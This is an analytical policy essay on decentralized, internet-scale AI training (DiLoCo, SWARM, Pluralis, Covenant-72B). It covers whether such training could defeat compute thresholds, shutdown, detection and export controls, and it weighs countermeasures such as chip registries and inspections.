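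Google has made DiLoCo less sensitive to failures. In the original method, every node waits for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, adds a central synchronizer that combines updates as soon as enough nodes have reported, and gives more weight to updates from nodes that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, 16 independent groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single group that could drop failed machines. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips. Because it needs a central synchronizer, this version suits a company with several sites better than a network without an organizer.

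### SWARM on consumer hardware

The company Pluralis has built most directly on the Yandex work. Its volunteer run had 303 participants, many with less than 100 Mb/s of bandwidth, and used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin writes that SWARM is the foundation of the system's design and that the company could not have built the system without Hivemind.

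Other parts of the Yandex designs did not work well in practice. Moshpit SGD needed several rounds of averaging and assumed groups of 50 to 100 nodes, while Pluralis had far fewer nodes at each stage. Pluralis replaced this with a single round of averaging that continues when nodes drop out. SWARM sent work to new nodes first to measure their speed, which slowed the whole network when weak machines kept joining and leaving. Pluralis moved new nodes to the back of the queue.

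Pluralis also redesigned the model to shrink the activations sent between stages to about a hundredth of their size. At 100 Mb/s, sending one set took 0.05 seconds instead of 5. Compression made the gradients 64 times smaller. Averaging remained unreliable, and some nodes averaged with only a tenth of their peers, but the model's error still fell much as it did in a conventional run.

The model had 7.5 billion parameters and processed 36 billion tokens in just over three weeks, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The run is the best evidence so far that ordinary people's GPUs can train a modern language model together. It used about 300 times less compute than Covenant-72B, and probably less than SWARM's main run.

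Pluralis may be able to make such runs faster. *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* (Zuo and Avraham, 2025) describes a method that lets nodes update their layers without waiting for one another and adjusts the updates to account for outdated gradients. The method cut training time by up to 45.9% in experiments on WikiText, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, but the volunteer run did not use it.

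### Anthropic's figures and the size of the gap

The companies' side of the comparison is also uncertain, because they rarely disclose their training compute. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) released some of Anthropic's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning.

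Compared with Covenant-72B, this gives:

10^26 / (4.8 × 10^23) ≈ 210

Most of the year's Claude models therefore used at most about 210 times as much compute as the largest known internet run, whereas Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much. If the gap were still shrinking fourfold each year, a 210-fold gap would take just under four years to close, compared with five for a 1,000-fold gap.

This does not show that the largest training runs have shrunk. Kaplan's statement covers most but not all Claude models, and one commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Fable and Mythos models used more. The statement also does not affect the estimate for Grok 4, which another company trained.

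Compute is a poor measure of how far behind the internet projects are. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low compute totals to rapid progress in algorithms. If Anthropic used less compute than outsiders assumed, better methods must account for more of its lead, and an internet project could not catch up just by adding machines. But if those methods became public, a much smaller network could train a powerful model. A network the size of Folding@home could reach a fifth of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, before subtracting any loss of efficiency from its large number of nodes.

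## Would training over the internet defeat compute thresholds, monitoring or export controls?

A compute threshold applies to a model's total training compute, so a developer who spreads a run over a thousand sites has the same duties as one who uses a single data center. Training over the internet can weaken such a rule only in practice, by making runs harder to find or stop. Export controls instead limit who can get the chips.

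### Stopping a run

Kryś and colleagues worry that governments could lose the option of shutting down a dangerous model. They cite Moshpit SGD as evidence that nodes can average their results without a master node. They cite Hivemind and INTELLECT-1 for the claim that a run survives the failure of a machine and accepts replacements.

The Yandex experiments support both claims, but only for accidental failures. When a cloud provider took back a preemptible machine, the others regrouped and continued. Nobody tried to switch off a whole network against its members' wishes, and the researchers could have ended most of their runs by returning the rented machines. The systems also have weak points. DeDLOC needs at least one backbone machine, and SWARM stops if all the nodes in any one stage go offline. A government would gain little by seizing machines one at a time, but it could order the organizers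 to stop.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis, the company that later built its volunteer run on SWARM, calls the loss of this option the "no-off problem". The paper describes a network that rewards contributors with a share in the model. The parameters stay divided among the participants, and nobody can extract a full copy without using more compute than retraining the model would take. The model keeps working as long as the machines still online can together hold all of it. Shutting it down would require its owners to give up their income and newcomers to refuse the chance to replace them.

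Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could disrupt a dangerous run by joining it and deliberately contributing bad gradients. This could work if the network relied on spot checks and made cheats forfeit a deposit, since a government could afford to lose many deposits. Better protection against saboteurs would make a run harder to stop. If the network could check all work almost perfectly and with little extra computation, Long thinks the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communication lines.

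In 2022, the Yandex researchers Gorbunov, Borzunov, Diskin and Ryabinin published a method in which some nodes check the others' work and can accuse them of cheating. Long notes that methods of this kind do not extend to models divided among nodes, and that SWARM assumes honest participants. Researchers have since adapted the SENTINEL checks to SWARM, so this gap is narrowing.

Despite the no-off problem, Long argues that open, shared training would lower the overall risk from advanced AI. Everyone could see the data and algorithms, which would make it harder to hide a flaw in the model. Contributors would have to agree on changes, and no single user could remove the safeguards, as anyone can with a downloaded model. Long also expects companies to race each other less, because a network that paid its members could gather far more computing power than any one company.

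The claim about racing is the weakest. Long compares Bitcoin's power use, about 17 gigawatts, with the 0.24 gigawatts that 350,000 H100s would draw, a ratio of 70. Bitcoin's machines cannot train neural networks, and even if they could, a single 5-gigawatt training run would reduce the ratio to about 3. The arguments about openness and shared control are more convincing, but they concern other dangers. A published training recipe helps people notice a problem but doesn't help them end the run. Long doesn't claim otherwise, and calls the no-off problem the "most significant long-term risk" of this approach.

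### Petals and the off switch

Petals raises a similar problem for models that are already trained. Borzunov and colleagues assume that many independent parties run its servers, so no single company could switch off the network.

Shutting down Petals would achieve little, because anyone can download BLOOM and run it elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments keep some control even over downloadable models, since running them at scale takes specialized hardware that usually sits in large data centers. Petals does little to weaken that control, because it is fast enough for a researcher but far too slow for a large business. It also relies on volunteers, since users don't have to host any part of the model. Borzunov and colleagues feared a shortage of servers and proposed rewarding hosts with points they could spend on faster service. A network that paid its hosts well would be closer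 to the one Long describes.

Petals comes up much less in the policy debate than SWARM. Rahman does not cite it, and Kryś and colleagues point to Prime Intellect's work when they mention decentralized inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, does list Petals among the networks that split a single request between machines in different places. Ansari argues that licenses and location rules become less effective when each country hosts only a fragment of the computation. Petals is a fair example because its test servers spanned two continents.

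Ansari adds that such a network at least has an identity that someone could monitor, whereas a model running on one person's computer has no network to watch. Compute thresholds cover neither case because they don't count inference, even though developers can now get better answers from the same model by using more computing power for each answer.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman's paper is the most direct attempt to find out whether many small sites could replace a large data center. Its simulation suggests that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only sites too small to require registration.

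Rahman correctly cites SWARM as evidence that a run can mix different types of hardware and tolerate failures. DeDLOC is further evidence for mixed hardware, though only with a tiny model. But Rahman's conclusion depends little on either ability. In the scenarios Rahman considers, mixed hardware would not beat uniform hardware, and data-center chips rarely fail. Meta recorded about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

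The estimates of scale are extrapolated from experiments with DiLoCo and related methods, and this extrapolation is the main source of uncertainty. Rahman fitted the simulation to runs with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, or copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. In most of the simulated runs, the largest loss of efficiency comes from averaging copies that have drifted apart, so the number of replicas strongly affects efficiency.

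The Covenant-72B training run partly tested the simulation. Its GPUs spent nearly all their time training, as the simulation predicted, and its compression worked better than Rahman had first assumed. But at most 20 participants contributed to each round, so the run provides little evidence about training with hundreds. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP uncertain.

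Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and can keep a run going for up to two years without being caught, but finds that six months would be enough to pass the thresholds. Passing a threshold is easier than matching a leading model because a threshold counts every operation, including those a scattered network wastes. A model trained this way could therefore exceed the limit and still be worse than one trained in a data center with the same compute.

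### Finding small sites

Rahman recommends several countermeasures and rates how well each would work against private groups and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
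| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

With a chip registry, owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. A registry is especially useful against distributed training, which wastes some computing power and therefore needs more chips. Future chips could also confirm their location by answering signals from servers at known sites. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Most chips already in use cannot do this. Rahman cites SWARM again because, if old and new hardware can work together, a registry that covers only new chips will miss part of a network.

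Rahman would add a memory limit to MIRI's proposed treaty, which defines a large cluster only by its processing speed. The treaty would then also cover any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, because memory determines how big a model one site can hold. By the paper's estimate, a developer who stayed below this limit would need about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality.

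More nodes mean more staff, any of whom might report the operation. Rahman would model a reward program on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which had passed the Senate when Rahman wrote, would offer similar rewards for reporting export violations.

The precedent for inspections is the visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear sites. Finding one node could expose the rest of the network. However, a run that tolerates failures could continue without that node, so Rahman advises coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites.

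Rahman rejects caps on internet speed, which would be an extreme burden on the public, and doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work. Rahman concludes that the recommended measures together would let AI governance continue "without loopholes". The paper's ratings do not support such a strong claim, because none of the four measures rates high against a state.

### Analysts disagree about the urgency

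The policy writer Dean Ball was skeptical of compute thresholds before decentralized training became a concern. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, he argues that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper, but that if regulators raise it, they miss models that have become capable with less compute.

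Ball thinks decentralized training would create another problfor "know your customer" rules, which require data centers to check who is using them. If the rules apply only to customers who use a lot of compute at one facility, a developer could split a training run across several facilities. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reports, and say it is hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. Ball considered a Folding@home for AI unlikely and wrote that nobody knew whether training would work across data centers with different owners or across different types of hardware. DeDLOC had already mixed hardware on a small scale, and Covenant-72B has since combined GPUs from many participants.

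In March 2025, Lynette Bye interviewed experts who were less worried for Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said fears about policy were overstated, because only about a dozen companies owned enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said it was almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

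Erdil's judgment still holds for frontier models, and Heim and Pilz's argument about ownership remains sound. The article's argument that even small facilities would need huge amounts of new fiber-optic cable, which would be easy to spot, has not held up. Covenant-72B was trained without such cable, though it is a much smaller model. The article also warned that reinforcement learning needs less communication and could change its conclusions. INTELLECT-2 began training with reinforcement learning the following month.

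Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to that run in *Import AI 409* by predicting that loose federations of organizations could pool their machines and compete to build advanced AI. Clark noted that much AI policy assumes only a few organizations can gather enough compute. Clark also predicted a run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was under way by then. But in *Import AI 449*, Clark calls the model "a long way from the frontier", since it used about 160 chips at a time while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

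In an April 2026 paper on hardware, Ansari warns that the physical detectability of frontier training "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps scaling. The warning is conditional, not a forecast based on new measurements, and it relies partly on Kryś and colleagues' account of models with 10 billion parameters. It is also compatible with what Heim and Pilz said, because a government might lose the ability to see training runs from outside and still know who had bought the chips.

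### Export controls and slow connections

The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Low-communication training reduces only the data that nodes send one another, so a developer needs at least as many chips as before to finish in the same time. In practice the developer needs more, to make up for lost efficiency.

For this reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant for the foreseeable future. They add that large companies can quickly adopt any technique that helps decentralized projects, and that fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, keeps good hardware expensive.

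Limits on networking speed are easier to get around than limits on processing speed, because a developer can compensate for slow connections with better algorithms but needs more chips to make up for slow ones. In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of chips that had high processing speeds and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which kept the processing speed of the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the US government dropped the networking test and relied on measures of processing performance.

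Ansari quotes other researchers who find the value of networking limits "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now run on about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Kryś and colleagues still see some use in controlling the equipment that connects chips within a node. In training Covenant-72B, for example, each participant relied on a group of B200s working closely together.

The current rules also focus on chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy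 for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Neither limit applies to the connections between machines.

Some export controls depend on who the customer is. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch elsewhere. Companies were unsure what still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report that BIS confirmed the headquarters requirement on May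 31, 2026.

The internet creates a more direct problem for export controls, because a developer can use chips in another country without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Because the rule focuses on data centers, it is better suited to companies that rent GPUs abroad than to networks of home computers.

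### What SWARM's T4s imply

Chips too weak for export controls to cover can train a language model together. SWARM's main run used 400 T4s, which Nvidia introduced in 2018. A T4 performs about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 1,040. The lowest limit in the 2023 rule was 1,600, and an H200 scores about 15,800.

They cannot easily replace advanced chips in a very large run. If SWARM's main run used 7 × 10^21 FLOP, as estimated earlier, the same 400 T4s would need about 110 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The number needed to get there in four weeks is:

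400 × 10^25 / (7 × 10^21) ≈ 570,000

This estimate generously assumes that a large network would be as efficient as a small one, and that the model had SWARM's shared layers. About 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do the same work in four weeks, so a developer without access to H100s would need more than fifty T4s to replace each one.
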